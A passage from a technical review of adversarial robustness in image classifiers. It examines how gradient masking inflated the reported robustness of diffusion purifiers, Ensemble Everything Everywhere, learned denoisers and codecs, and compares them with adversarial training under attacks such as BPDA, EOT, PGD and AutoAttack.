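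Randomness is another part of the explanation. In an ImageNet experiment by Liu and Wei, BPDA left a diffusion purifier with 63.7% accuracy when the noise varied, but 29.5% when the attacker and the defence used the same noise. The purifier moves images just as far in both cases. So the identity is a usable substitute for the purifier's derivative when the noise is fixed, though probably still worse than the real derivative.

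### Robustness with the noise fixed

That experiment is part of Liu and Wei's larger attempt to separate two sources of robustness. The first, which they call "bona fide", is the robustness that remains when the attacker knows the purifier's noise. The second is the robustness the defence gains because the noise at test time differs from the noise the attacker used.

To see how each part arises, they purified many slightly changed copies of one CIFAR-10 image, each at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.004 from the copies' centre. With new noise for each copy, the purified images lay 3.282 from their centre on average. With the same noise for every copy, that distance fell to 0.241. The purifier therefore pulls neighbouring images together when the noise is fixed, and the wide scatter comes from the noise changing between runs.

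This squeezing is a real defence. If it shrinks changes to about a quarter of their size, an attack at 8/255 affects the classifier like one at 2/255. An attacker can do somewhat better by choosing changes that shrink less than average. Adding more noise shrinks changes further, and accuracy under attack rises as well.

| Noise level reached | Average size of a change after purification (before = 1) | Accuracy under attack, noise known |
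|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

Liu and Wei could roughly predict these accuracies without running an attack on the purifier. They measured how large a change has to be to fool the classifier on purified images, then calculated how many images would survive once the purifier had shrunk the attacker's change. For level 100, they predicted 26.0% and measured 23.7%. For DDIM, which denoises without adding fresh noise, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. The prediction was less accurate for a version that skips the initial noise, where they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9%. Still, the results are good evidence that the robustness that remains when the noise is fixed comes from this shrinking rather than bad gradients.

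The part due to randomness was larger. The table shows accuracy under the attacks, with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and BPDA on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Noise used by the attacker | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New noise at every step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Average over several draws (EOT) | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| One fixed draw, tested on a different fixed draw | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| One fixed draw, tested on the same draw | 23.7% | 29.5% |

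EOT lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 13 points, leaving it 36 points above the accuracy measured when the attacker knew the noise. Liu and Wei also cite a separate study by Liu and colleagues, who also gave the attacker the noise and measured 16.8% accuracy for DiffPure. So the large drop doesn't depend on one team's code, although the exact figure seems to.

They conclude that most of the robustness reported for diffusion purifiers comes from gradient masking, and that EOT doesn't remove it. In their view, EOT is a transfer attack, because it optimises the image against an average of many purifiers, while the test uses one particular noise draw. The cosine similarity between the perturbation EOT finds and the one PGD finds when it knows the noise was 0.17, compared with 0.08 between the perturbations from two attacks that each used a different fixed draw.

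### Should the attacker know the noise?

In the white-box threat model, the values drawn at test time stay secret, so the fixed-noise test gives the attacker more information than that threat model allows. A defender can draw the noise after the image arrives and keep it secret. The attack that lowers accuracy to 23.7% is also closely fitted to one draw of the noise. With another draw, accuracy on the same images is 77.4%, so the attack would work poorly against the defence as normally run.

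The test is still realistic in some situations. A defender may fix the random seed so that the system gives the same answer every time, or use a random number generator that the attacker can predict. An attacker may also be able to submit the same image repeatedly until it fools the classifier under one draw of the noise, without needing to know that draw.

Liu and Wei are right that a defence's total robustness combines two different things, but calling all of the second gradient masking seems too strong. When the noise is secret, there may be no small change that fools the classifier under most draws of the noise, in which case better gradients would not help an attacker find one.

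Their own cosines can be used to estimate how well an attacker could do without knowing the noise. Suppose the best directions for any two draws have a cosine of 0.08. Averaging the directions over infinitely many draws gives the highest average cosine that any single direction can have with them, which is √0.08, or about 0.28. EOT reached 0.17, so it could still improve, but no direction chosen without knowing the noise could come close to 1. (This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that each draw has one best direction and ignores curvature.)

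Other results also suggest that part of the gap comes from weak attacks. Lee and Kim reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84% without knowing the noise, well below the 59.3% that Liu and Wei measured with EOT on a similar defence. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of draws per step from one to five and then ten, their attack's success rate against DiffPure rose from 49.0% to 63.6% and 67.4%. At a budget of 8/255, the attack with five draws succeeded on 97.8% of the images without knowing the noise or using DiffPure's own gradients. The noise therefore gives little protection on ImageNet-sized photographs once the budget is large enough.

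Provided the attack is strong, the random-noise result is the relevant one for a defender who keeps the noise secret and makes one prediction per image. The fixed-noise result is more useful for testing whether the purification itself adds robustness.

### DiffAttack and the problem of depth

Kang and colleagues combined checkpointing with a second change meant to counter vanishing gradients. An ordinary attack measures the loss only at the classifier, after the gradient has a hundred or more steps to travel back through. DiffAttack adds a loss at intermediate steps as well, which rewards the attacker for making the image during denoising differ from the image at the same noise level on the way up. The full objective is

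$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dev}}$$

where the second term is the average of these differences and λ is its weight. If denoising goes wrong early, the final image is more likely to end up in the wrong class.

DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the original 70.64% to 46.88%. Lee and Kim measured almost the same accuracy, 46.84%, and Liu and Wei cite a third result, 45.83%, from Li and colleagues. Such close agreement is partly luck, because every accuracy that Kang and colleagues report for DiffAttack is a multiple of 1/128, so they probably tested about 128 images, which would mean a standard error of around 4 points. But three groups using different attacks all found a robust accuracy of around 46% for DiffPure, which makes this the best-tested claim about any diffusion purifier.

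It also suggests that vanishing gradients were never a serious obstacle. Lee and Kim got the same result with an ordinary loss and a 20-step copy. Wang and colleagues compared the two losses on the same small purifier, and attacks made with the ordinary loss transferred slightly better to DiffPure, succeeding 63.6% of the time compared with 60.0%. As with the two-pixel Defense-GAN, a long loop doesn't have to produce a useless gradient. Checkpointing deals with the memory problem, so of the three obstacles, only randomness still limits the attacker much.

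### DiffBreak and a different measure of distortion

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) reported a far more complete failure in *DiffBreak*. Their attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes that spread over large areas of an image. These changes are hard for a denoiser to remove because they look more like natural variation than noise.

The attack limits distortion using LPIPS, a perceptual distance, instead of the ℓ∞ norm. LPIPS compares the features a neural network computes for the original and altered images, so a gentle change in brightness across the sky can count as small even if many pixels change by more than 8/255. DiffBreak's success rates therefore can't be compared directly with the 46% from ℓ∞ attacks, because the same defence could fall to 0% accuracy under one measure and keep half its accuracy under the other.

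Wang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by limiting DiffBreak to an LPIPS distance of 0.0258, the distance their own ℓ∞ attack had produced. Under this limit, DiffBreak succeeded 53.0% of the time against DiffPure in their transfer test, compared with 63.6% for their attack. This suggests that some of DiffBreak's advantage comes from a looser limit, though it doesn't show that DiffBreak is weak when it attacks a purifier directly.

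Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, ran the low-frequency attack directly on a version of DiffPure and found 0% accuracy. They had no part in designing DiffPure or DiffBreak, so their result independently confirms the attack under its own measure of distortion.

### TARO

TARO is a newer purifier, from May 2026, that adjusts an image by repeated optimisation. At each step it adds noise to the current image at two or three different levels and denoises each copy. The copy with more noise loses more of the adversarial change but also loses detail, while the one with less noise keeps both. With two copies, TARO moves the image towards the target

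$$u_{\text{coarse}} + \gamma\,(u_{\text{fine}} - u_{\text{coarse}})$$

where γ sets how much of the fine copy's detail to put back. In the ℓ∞ tests, γ = 1.5 worked best.

In the main results, the version with two noise levels kept 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT at 8/255, and the version with three kept 88.57%, compared with about 93% without an attack. Both figures are far above DiffPure's and also above the 66.01% kept by the best adversarially trained network in the same comparison.

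But Wesego and Rooshenas used a one-step approximation to the gradient for this attack instead of differentiating through the whole optimisation. They also ran only 20 iterations, a tenth as many as Lee and Kim used. When they unrolled the full loop and applied AutoAttack with EOT to 128 images, the version with two noise levels kept 71.09% accuracy. So a better gradient lowered the measured accuracy by 17 points, even though this attack had been much weaker than PGD against other diffusion purifiers.

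Another of their results suggests that the main attack was too weak. They also tested an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which would change each colour value by only 0.009 if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. As expected, DiffPure and the other purifiers in their comparison were more robust at this budget than at 8/255, but TARO with two noise levels was much less robust at the ℓ2 budget, scoring 69.21%. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute this to ℓ2 changes being smoother and harder to correct. That's possible, and an ℓ2 attack can also change a few pixels by more than 8/255. But the ℓ∞ attack could equally have missed adversarial examples within its own budget. One could check by clipping the successful ℓ2 changes to 8/255 and testing them again.

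TARO's code also contains an instruction to treat the target as a constant when the purifier updates the image. If an attacker differentiated through this code unchanged, the gradient would omit the denoiser's response to the input, much as it would lose information at a rounding step. Wesego and Rooshenas therefore removed the instruction and repeated the PGD attack. For the version with three noise levels, accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.57% to 87.13%, so this instruction isn't the main source of the apparent robustness, although the test still used only 20 iterations.

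A hybrid version, which adds a model of adversarial changes trained on examples of them, does better in the stronger tests. It kept 87.50% accuracy under the unrolled attack and 90.10% under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack. The low-frequency test used 64 images in each of three trials. If these figures hold up, the hybrid is much more robust than any purifier that Lee and Kim examined.

But these figures come from TARO's own designers, just as DiffPure's 70.64% came from its own designers. The most useful independent test would combine exact gradients through the whole loop with several hundred iterations of PGD and EOT, since the published tests use either the full gradient or PGD, but not both.

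## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: a differentiable defence with unhelpful gradients

Attacks on DISCO and the diffusion purifiers became much stronger once researchers computed the gradient exactly instead of approximating it. But even an exact gradient can be unhelpful. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defence, is differentiable at almost every point, but an attacker who follows its gradient makes little progress.

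### How the defence works

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence inspired by the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and so never judges an object from a single still image. The defence shrinks a 32 × 32 photograph to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, enlarges the copies back to full size, and stacks all four versions into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The paper gives the strength of the noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, three to six times the attacker's usual budget of 0.031.

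The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer. When they altered an image to fool the last layer, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still assigned it to its original class. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mostly affected layers in the same group. But each attack targeted only one layer, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small change that fools all the layers together.

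The last part is CrossMax, a rule for combining the layers' predictions:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's highest logit.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest value that any predictor gives that class.
3. Score each class by its median across the predictors, or by its k-th highest value when the predictors are layers of one network.

Suppose an attacker has fooled the third of three predictors, and their logits for "cat" and "dog" are (2, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 9). A plain average picks "dog", by 3.67 to 1.67. After the first step of CrossMax, the logits are (0, −1), (0, −2) and (−9, 0). The second step changes nothing, because the highest value for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so CrossMax picks "cat" despite the third predictor's very confident mistake.

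### The claimed robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, with a budget of 8/255. They tested on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes. None of the models in the table had adversarial training.

| Model | Headline accuracy under attack | AutoAttack's final count |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network with CrossMax across its layers | 53.12% | 43.75% |
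| CIFAR-10, three such networks combined | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-100, one network with CrossMax across its layers | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100, three such networks combined | 48.16% | 37.32% |

The best adversarially trained models at the time scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, so the defence's headline figures were slightly below the best on CIFAR-10 and above it on CIFAR-100.

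The gap between the two columns probably comes from the defence's randomness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the accuracy when the attacked images are run through the network again, with new random values, so the network may correctly classify an image that fooled it during the attack. AutoAttack's count is lower because it counts an image as misclassified once the attack has fooled the network. This penalises a random classifier for errors it sometimes makes by chance, but on this count the CIFAR-100 result falls below the earlier record.

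"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" also tests for gradient masking by replacing the k-th-highest rule with a plain average, on the reasoning that this should destroy the robustness if the rule was hiding the gradient. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, the change lowered accuracy under attack from 57.81% to 39.06%, which was judged too small a loss to indicate accidental masking. But both versions kept the random steps and the two subtractions, so masking from either source would have protected both. A better test would have made adversarial examples on the averaged version and tried them on the original.

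### The re-evaluation and its error

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2024) argued that the defence is not robust. With the random steps switched on, the loss surface around an image is spiky, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Fixing the random values makes the surface smoother, but a local minimum remains, which can trap an attack that is minimising its objective.

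These obstacles need different remedies. EOT smooths out the spikes that come from randomness by averaging over many draws, but it does not change the shape that remains when the random values are fixed. If the combining rule causes that shape, an attacker can treat the rule as BPDA treats rounding, using the real CrossMax in the forward pass and the derivative of a plain average in the backward pass. The attack by Zhang and colleagues also ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. This fits neither category, because it changes where the search starts without changing how the gradient is calculated.

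Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack code mistakenly measured each round's budget from the already altered image instead of the original. When he reran it, the largest change to a pixel value was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. The first author and the senior author both accepted the correction in December 2024.

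The near-zero accuracy first reported for this attack therefore does not show how robust the defence is at 8/255. Fort also objected that the attack targeted a quick demonstration version of the model. He ran his own adaptive attack, within the correct budget, on a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a ResNet152, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100.

He calls this "non-trivial" robustness, which is fair, since an undefended network would normally score about 0%. But the paper had claimed 46.29% for a single network of this type. If the new figure is near 20%, an attack by one of the defence's own designers removed about half of the claimed robustness by finding adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed. The 20% is also only an upper bound on the network's robustness.

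Fort adds that some of the successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience an altered image of a house that the model classified as a road, and an altered image of the sea that it classified as a mountain. Most people agreed with the model. If this were common, some of the lost accuracy would reflect images that had become ambiguous. Two selected images and a short list of possible answers are not enough to show that it is common.

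### How an exact gradient misleads

CrossMax makes the gradient depend on whichever predictor currently supplies the k-th highest score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted this, because the attacker's target then changes as the attack proceeds. A simplified example, which takes the middle of three margins and leaves out the subtractions, shows what it does to PGD. Let u and v be the attacker's changes to two pixels, each limited to 0.03, and let the predictors' margins for the correct class be

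$$m_1 = 1.0 - 100u + 60v,\qquad m_2 = 0.9 + 60u - 100v,\qquad m_3 = 3$$

At the start, the middle margin is m₁ = 1.0. Following its gradient, the attacker raises u and lowers v. A step of 0.01 lowers m₁ to −0.6 but raises m₂ to 2.5, making m₂ the middle margin. The gradient of m₂ points the other way, so the next step returns the image to where it began, and PGD repeats these two steps forever. Smaller steps don't help, because the middle margin then stays around 0.95.

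An attacker who follows the gradient of the average of the three margins instead raises both pixels. At (0.03, 0.03), m₁ is −0.2 and m₂ is −0.3, so the middle margin is negative and the classifier is wrong. PGD missed this adversarial example even though it was within the budget. The gradients PGD used were exact, but each described only one predictor and stopped applying when another predictor's margin became the middle one.

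PGD fails here partly because it keeps only the signs of the gradient. If it also used the magnitudes, two successive steps would not quite cancel, and the attack would move slowly towards the adversarial example. It is uncertain whether PGD fails in the same way against the full defence, because that defence has dozens of layers and random noise.

The example also suggests how a model with misleading gradients could still produce the most striking evidence for the defence. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan let an attack change a photograph freely, the result looked like the target class to a person, as when a pear became two apples or a cloud became a snowy mountain. They argued that a model with such interpretable attacks should also be robust. But these attacks took 400 steps and could change pixels by up to 128/255, 16 times the usual limit of 8/255. Over that distance, the errors in individual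 gradients can average out, while an attack held to the usual limit has much less room for this to happen.

### A denoiser that resists AutoAttack

This kind of masking can occur without randomness or unusual combining rules. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a direct path from its input to its output that normally helps gradients pass through. They froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on PGD examples, using a tiny learning rate and at most one pass through the data.

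The combined model kept the classifier's accuracy on clean images, and 50 steps of PGD with five restarts lowered that accuracy by only a few percentage points, but a variant of BPDA succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The training recipe produced models with masked gradients every time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and checks for numerical errors found none.

BPDA may work on the denoiser, even though the network already has a derivative, because a skip connection makes it return its input plus a correction. If the correction is small but changes steeply from point to point, the model behaves like the sine function in the thermometer section, where the identity was a better guide than the exact derivative. This explanation is plausible, but BPDA's success doesn't prove it.

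Attacks that don't use gradients were partly effective against a single masked model. Boytsov and colleagues blocked those too by picking one of three masked models at random for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, with an adversarially trained classifier behind the denoisers, this ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Without adversarial training, the adaptive attack reduced accuracy to almost zero.

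The version of AutoAttack for randomised models contains only gradient attacks, so it is weakest when a defence combines randomness with masked gradients. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used this version for their headline results. During development they had used the full set of attacks, including the gradient-free Square attack, and reported that two gradient attacks accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. This is limited reassurance, because randomness can weaken Square too, as the results for the denoisers show.

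### Masking learned from single-step attacks

The denoiser learned to mask its gradients during training, as networks trained on single-step adversarial examples can. Gomes found that single-step training is unstable and led to masking in one run but not in another. The second and third rows of the table both show networks trained with the fast gradient sign method at 8/255. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are two published defences that also train on altered images. The last column gives the average cosine between the change made by a single-step attack and the change found by ten steps of PGD.

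| CIFAR-10 network | One step, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Trained on single-step examples, good run | 33.5% | 27.5% | 7.0% | 0% | 26.0% | 0.70 |
| Trained on single-step examples, bad run | 73.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
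| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |

In the bad run, the gradient is misleading for an attacker who takes one large step, but PGD recomputes it after each small step and soon finds an adversarial example. The denoisers are harder to attack because their training used PGD and produced a loss surface that defeats PGD too.

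### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five kinds of result that suggest masked gradients. Thermometer encoding showed the second kind, and Defense-GAN showed the third. The last column gives the evidence on each kind from the published tests of Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Ensemble Everything Everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | An iterative attack should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck | Headline results cover only iterative attacks |
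| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker does, and more | Not seen in development; final tests had no black-box attack |
| Attacks with no limit succeed less than 100% of the time | With no limit, an attacker can replace the image entirely | Pictures of attacks with large budgets, but no success rates |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | A gradient attack should search better than chance | No result in the main tests |
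| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one | Accuracy falls as the budget grows, but in simpler ensembles without the multi-resolution input |

None of the five signs clearly appeared, mostly because the tests that could have revealed them were missing or covered only part of the defence. Testing for the third sign would have taken little extra work, since the attacks with large budgets already existed.

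Adversarial Interpolation, in the previous table, shows two signs clearly. PGD with no limit on the perturbation fails on 4% of the images, and doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers accuracy by only 3.5 points. Feature Scatter is less obviously wrong, since it passes the no-limit test and loses 6 points when the budget doubles. But PGD overestimated its robustness by almost as much, since AutoAttack reduced both defences to 39% accuracy.

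### A defence that passed

Athalye and colleagues warned that their checklist might not cover every case, but researchers began to cite passing it as proof that a defence didn't rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) adds Gaussian noise inside a network, usually to its weights, and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its designers reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues compared networks with and without PNI by attacking both with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. The EOT attack averaged gradients over 25 random draws per step for the ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S, a vision transformer.

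| Network and budget | Without PNI, PGD | With PNI, PGD | With PNI, PGD and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, all 1,000 classes, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

At 4/255, the noise seemed to raise the ResNet's robustness by almost ten points, but EOT showed that the noise lowered it by more than six. Most of the remaining 44.50% presumably comes from the adversarial training, since the network was more robust without noise.

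The counterexample is weakened by combining two separate sets of experiments, since Popovic and colleagues took the result that PNI passes the checklist from PNI's designers and don't report repeating the checks on their own networks. The conclusion is still persuasive, because there is a simple reason noise could get past the checklist. Three of the five signs compare one attack with another, and the other two check that an attack succeeds more often with a larger budget and always succeeds with no limit. If noise weakens all the attacks by similar amounts, they keep their expected ranking, and a large enough budget still overcomes the noise.

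If a black-box attack finds adversarial examples that a white-box attack missed, the white-box result overstated the model's robustness, whether because of the defence or a badly chosen step size. A clean checklist shows only that the attacks' results were consistent with one another. They may all have missed the same adversarial examples. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list but accept that even this may not catch every case. EOT wouldn't have helped with the denoiser on its own, which has no randomness to average over.

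### Measuring masking as a quantity

Gomes wanted a number instead of a list of yes-or-no tests, so that researchers could compare how much different networks mask their gradients. He tried several, including the size of the gradient and the error of a straight-line approximation to the network's output. He recommends two, the cosine in the table above and a similar cosine between successive PGD iterations. Both need much less computation than AutoAttack, and both tended to be low where a one-step attack greatly overestimated robustness.

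A low cosine also does not reliably indicate masked gradients. The undefended ResNet-18 scores 0.06, slightly lower than the network from the bad training run, yet PGD immediately reduces its accuracy to 0%. The cosine seems to measure how sharply the loss surface bends, and it bends sharply in ordinary networks too. Adversarial Interpolation scores far higher, at 0.45, although PGD overestimates its robustness the most.

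The cosine also depends on PGD finding the right direction. Against a model like the denoiser, PGD finds a bad direction, and two bad directions that agree would still score well. Against a randomised defence, noise alone could lower the score even when the average gradient is useful. Gomes adds that scores vary with the network's architecture, so a researcher first needs a network of the same type that is known to be robust.

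## Adversarial training and realistic compression: what remained when gradients were exposed

Ensemble Everything Everywhere resisted PGD at least partly because its gradient was a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. Some other models have useful gradients and still classify many attacked images correctly. The most thoroughly tested of these were adversarially trained.

### Training against the worst case

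Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the highest loss an attacker could reach:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, while the defender solves the outer minimisation. A deep network has no formula for the inner maximum, so training approximates it by running PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the altered images. Training commonly uses ten PGD steps, which makes each iteration take about nine times as much compute, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

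The two-pixel classifier has margin z = 40x₁ − 30x₂ − 10, so changing each pixel by up to 0.03 lowers the margin by at most 0.03 × (40 + 30) = 2.1. The image (0.6, 0.4) therefore has a worst-case margin of −0.1 and a worst-case loss of 0.74, which is the inner maximum. If training changes the constant from −10 to −9, the worst-case margin rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.34. But this also moves the decision boundary towards images of the other class, and the classifier may get some of them wrong. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images, and this is one way it can happen.

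Multiplying the logits by 100, which is roughly what defensive distillation did, makes the worst-case margin −10 and the worst-case loss 10. An exact inner maximisation would therefore penalise a network for masking its gradients in this way. But PGD would compute a gradient of zero and stay at the original image, where the loss is almost zero, so training with PGD could favour such a network.

Whether adversarial training exposes the gradient depends on the attack it uses. Training with one-step attacks fails most clearly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one-step training on CIFAR-10 gave 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255, the network classified 84.89% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Starting the one-step attack from a random point raised accuracy under attack to 35.77% at 8/255, but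 it fell to 0% at 10/255. Networks have more difficulty defeating ten-step PGD by masking their gradients, but training on PGD examples doesn't guarantee that gradients are exposed, since Boytsov and colleagues trained their gradient-masking denoisers that way.

### Results under stronger attacks

In the 2018 survey, the original adversarially trained model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with a perturbation limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues judged that this model didn't obfuscate its gradients, because their ordinary attacks often succeeded and its designers had already tested for all five warning signs.

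Passing those tests isn't proof, but later results support the judgement. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack. This combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and the gradient-free Square attack. In late 2020, RobustBench listed the original model at 44.04%, three points below the 2018 figure. By contrast, DiffPure lost about 24 points when researchers computed its gradient properly. Gomes uses such drops to test for masking, because a stronger attack shouldn't greatly reduce a robust model's accuracy.

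| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Original adversarially trained model | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on the leaderboard in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse added | 93.63% | 75.28% |

The model in the last row still held the record when Bunzel (2026) surveyed the leaderboard in *VanillaBench*. Its accuracy on clean images is 5.9 points below the best undefended model's. The diffusion purifiers and TARO aren't in this comparison because RobustBench normally excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop.

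The 75.28% figure warrants some caution. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added MeanSparse to the 2024 model after training. Before each activation function, it replaces every value close to its channel's average with the average itself. This gives the network many flat regions where the derivative is zero, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it "masks the gradient".

The MeanSparse paper gives some evidence that the improvement is real. On a smaller adversarially trained network, MeanSparse raised accuracy under the Square attack from 57.37% to 60.30%, and masked gradients can't explain this because Square doesn't use gradients. When MeanSparse was added to a network without adversarial training, accuracy at 8/255 stayed at practically zero, so the flat regions didn't stop the attack there. The paper also tests an attack that avoids changing the flattened values, and the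 smaller network kept a gain of two points. But that attack doesn't replace the zero derivative in the flat regions. BPDA would be a more direct test because it could use the identity's derivative there. Until someone runs it on the record model, 73.71% is the safer figure for adversarial training.

Bartoldson and colleagues reached that figure by training on 300 million synthetic images. They predict that larger models and more data would bring robust accuracy to about 90%, but estimate that reaching human performance this way would take around 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre graphics cards. In a small study, they also found that people agreed with the original label for only about 90% of the attacked images, because some of the changes had made the object look like something else. If that estimate is right, images changed in this way account for at most 10 points of the model's 26% error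 rate, and the remaining 16 or more are genuine mistakes.

### Learned compression and realism

JPEG compression failed as a defence once attackers used BPDA. Learned codecs also compress images, but they use one neural network to encode the image and another to rebuild it. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, ETH Zürich, 2025) tested whether such codecs protect an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

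Designers usually judge a codec by its distortion, the average distance between the original image and the rebuilt one. Suppose a codec discards the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. The rebuilt image with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the plausible patterns, which is a green blur. It is close to the original pixel by pixel, but real photographs of trees don't look like that. A realistic codec draws sharp leaves instead, although they may not be the right ones. Formally, realism is

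$$\mathcal{R} = -d\big(p_{\hat X},\,p_X\big)$$

where p_X is the distribution of natural images, p_X̂ is the distribution of rebuilt images, and d measures how different they are. Realism is highest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda\mathcal{D} - \beta\mathcal{R}$$

where the first term is the size of the compressed file, 𝒟 is the distortion, and λ and β set how much distortion and realism count.

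Räber and colleagues argue that realism helps in two ways. The classifier receives the kind of image it was trained on, and the generated detail obscures the adversarial change. The second reason seems weaker, because these codecs are deterministic and the detail they generate depends on the attacker's image. In the study's examples, the attack also altered the generated texture.

### Attacks on the codecs

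Räber and colleagues compared Hyperprior, which has low realism, with HiFiC, a related codec trained to be realistic. MRIC and CRDR allow a cleaner comparison because each has an adjustable realism setting. They used five main attacks:

- **Direct gradients:** PGD differentiates through the codec and the classifier.
- **Identity BPDA:** the identity function replaces the codec's derivative.
- **U-Net BPDA:** the derivative comes from a U-Net, an image-to-image network trained to imitate the codec.
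- **Codec attack:** the attacker makes the rebuilt image as different as possible from the input and ignores the classifier.
- **Changed realism:** the derivative comes from the same codec at a different realism setting.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier at 8/255.

| Codec | Realism | No attack | Direct gradients | Identity BPDA | U-Net BPDA | Codec attack | Changed realism |
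|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.73% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% | 78.67% | – |
| HiFiC | High | 61.53% | 6.65% | 32.19% | 7.98% | 55.37% | – |
| MRIC | Low | 52.80% | 12.20% | – | – | – | 12.20% |
| MRIC | High | 63.06% | 21.98% | – | – | – | 21.10% |
| CRDR | Low | 46.02% | 8.60% | 33.58% | 12.12% | 36.96% | 8.60% |
| CRDR | High | 61.72% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% | 49.35% | 21.18% |

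Under the strongest attack in each row, the more realistic codec always does better. Its higher accuracy on clean images explains only part of the advantage. With CRDR, 34% of the originally correct answers stay correct at high realism and 19% at low realism. With MRIC, the shares are 33% and 23%.

Hyperprior is a clear case of masked gradients. Its own gradient is useless to the attacker, since replacing it with a random vector gives almost the same accuracy. But BPDA finds an adversarial example for nearly every image.

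### Is the remaining robustness gradient masking?

Räber and colleagues conclude that the advantage of realism isn't due to gradient masking. Their best argument is that CRDR behaves differently from Hyperprior. Attacks on CRDR work much better with direct gradients than with the identity as a substitute, and slightly better than with the U-Net, so the codec's derivative carries useful information.

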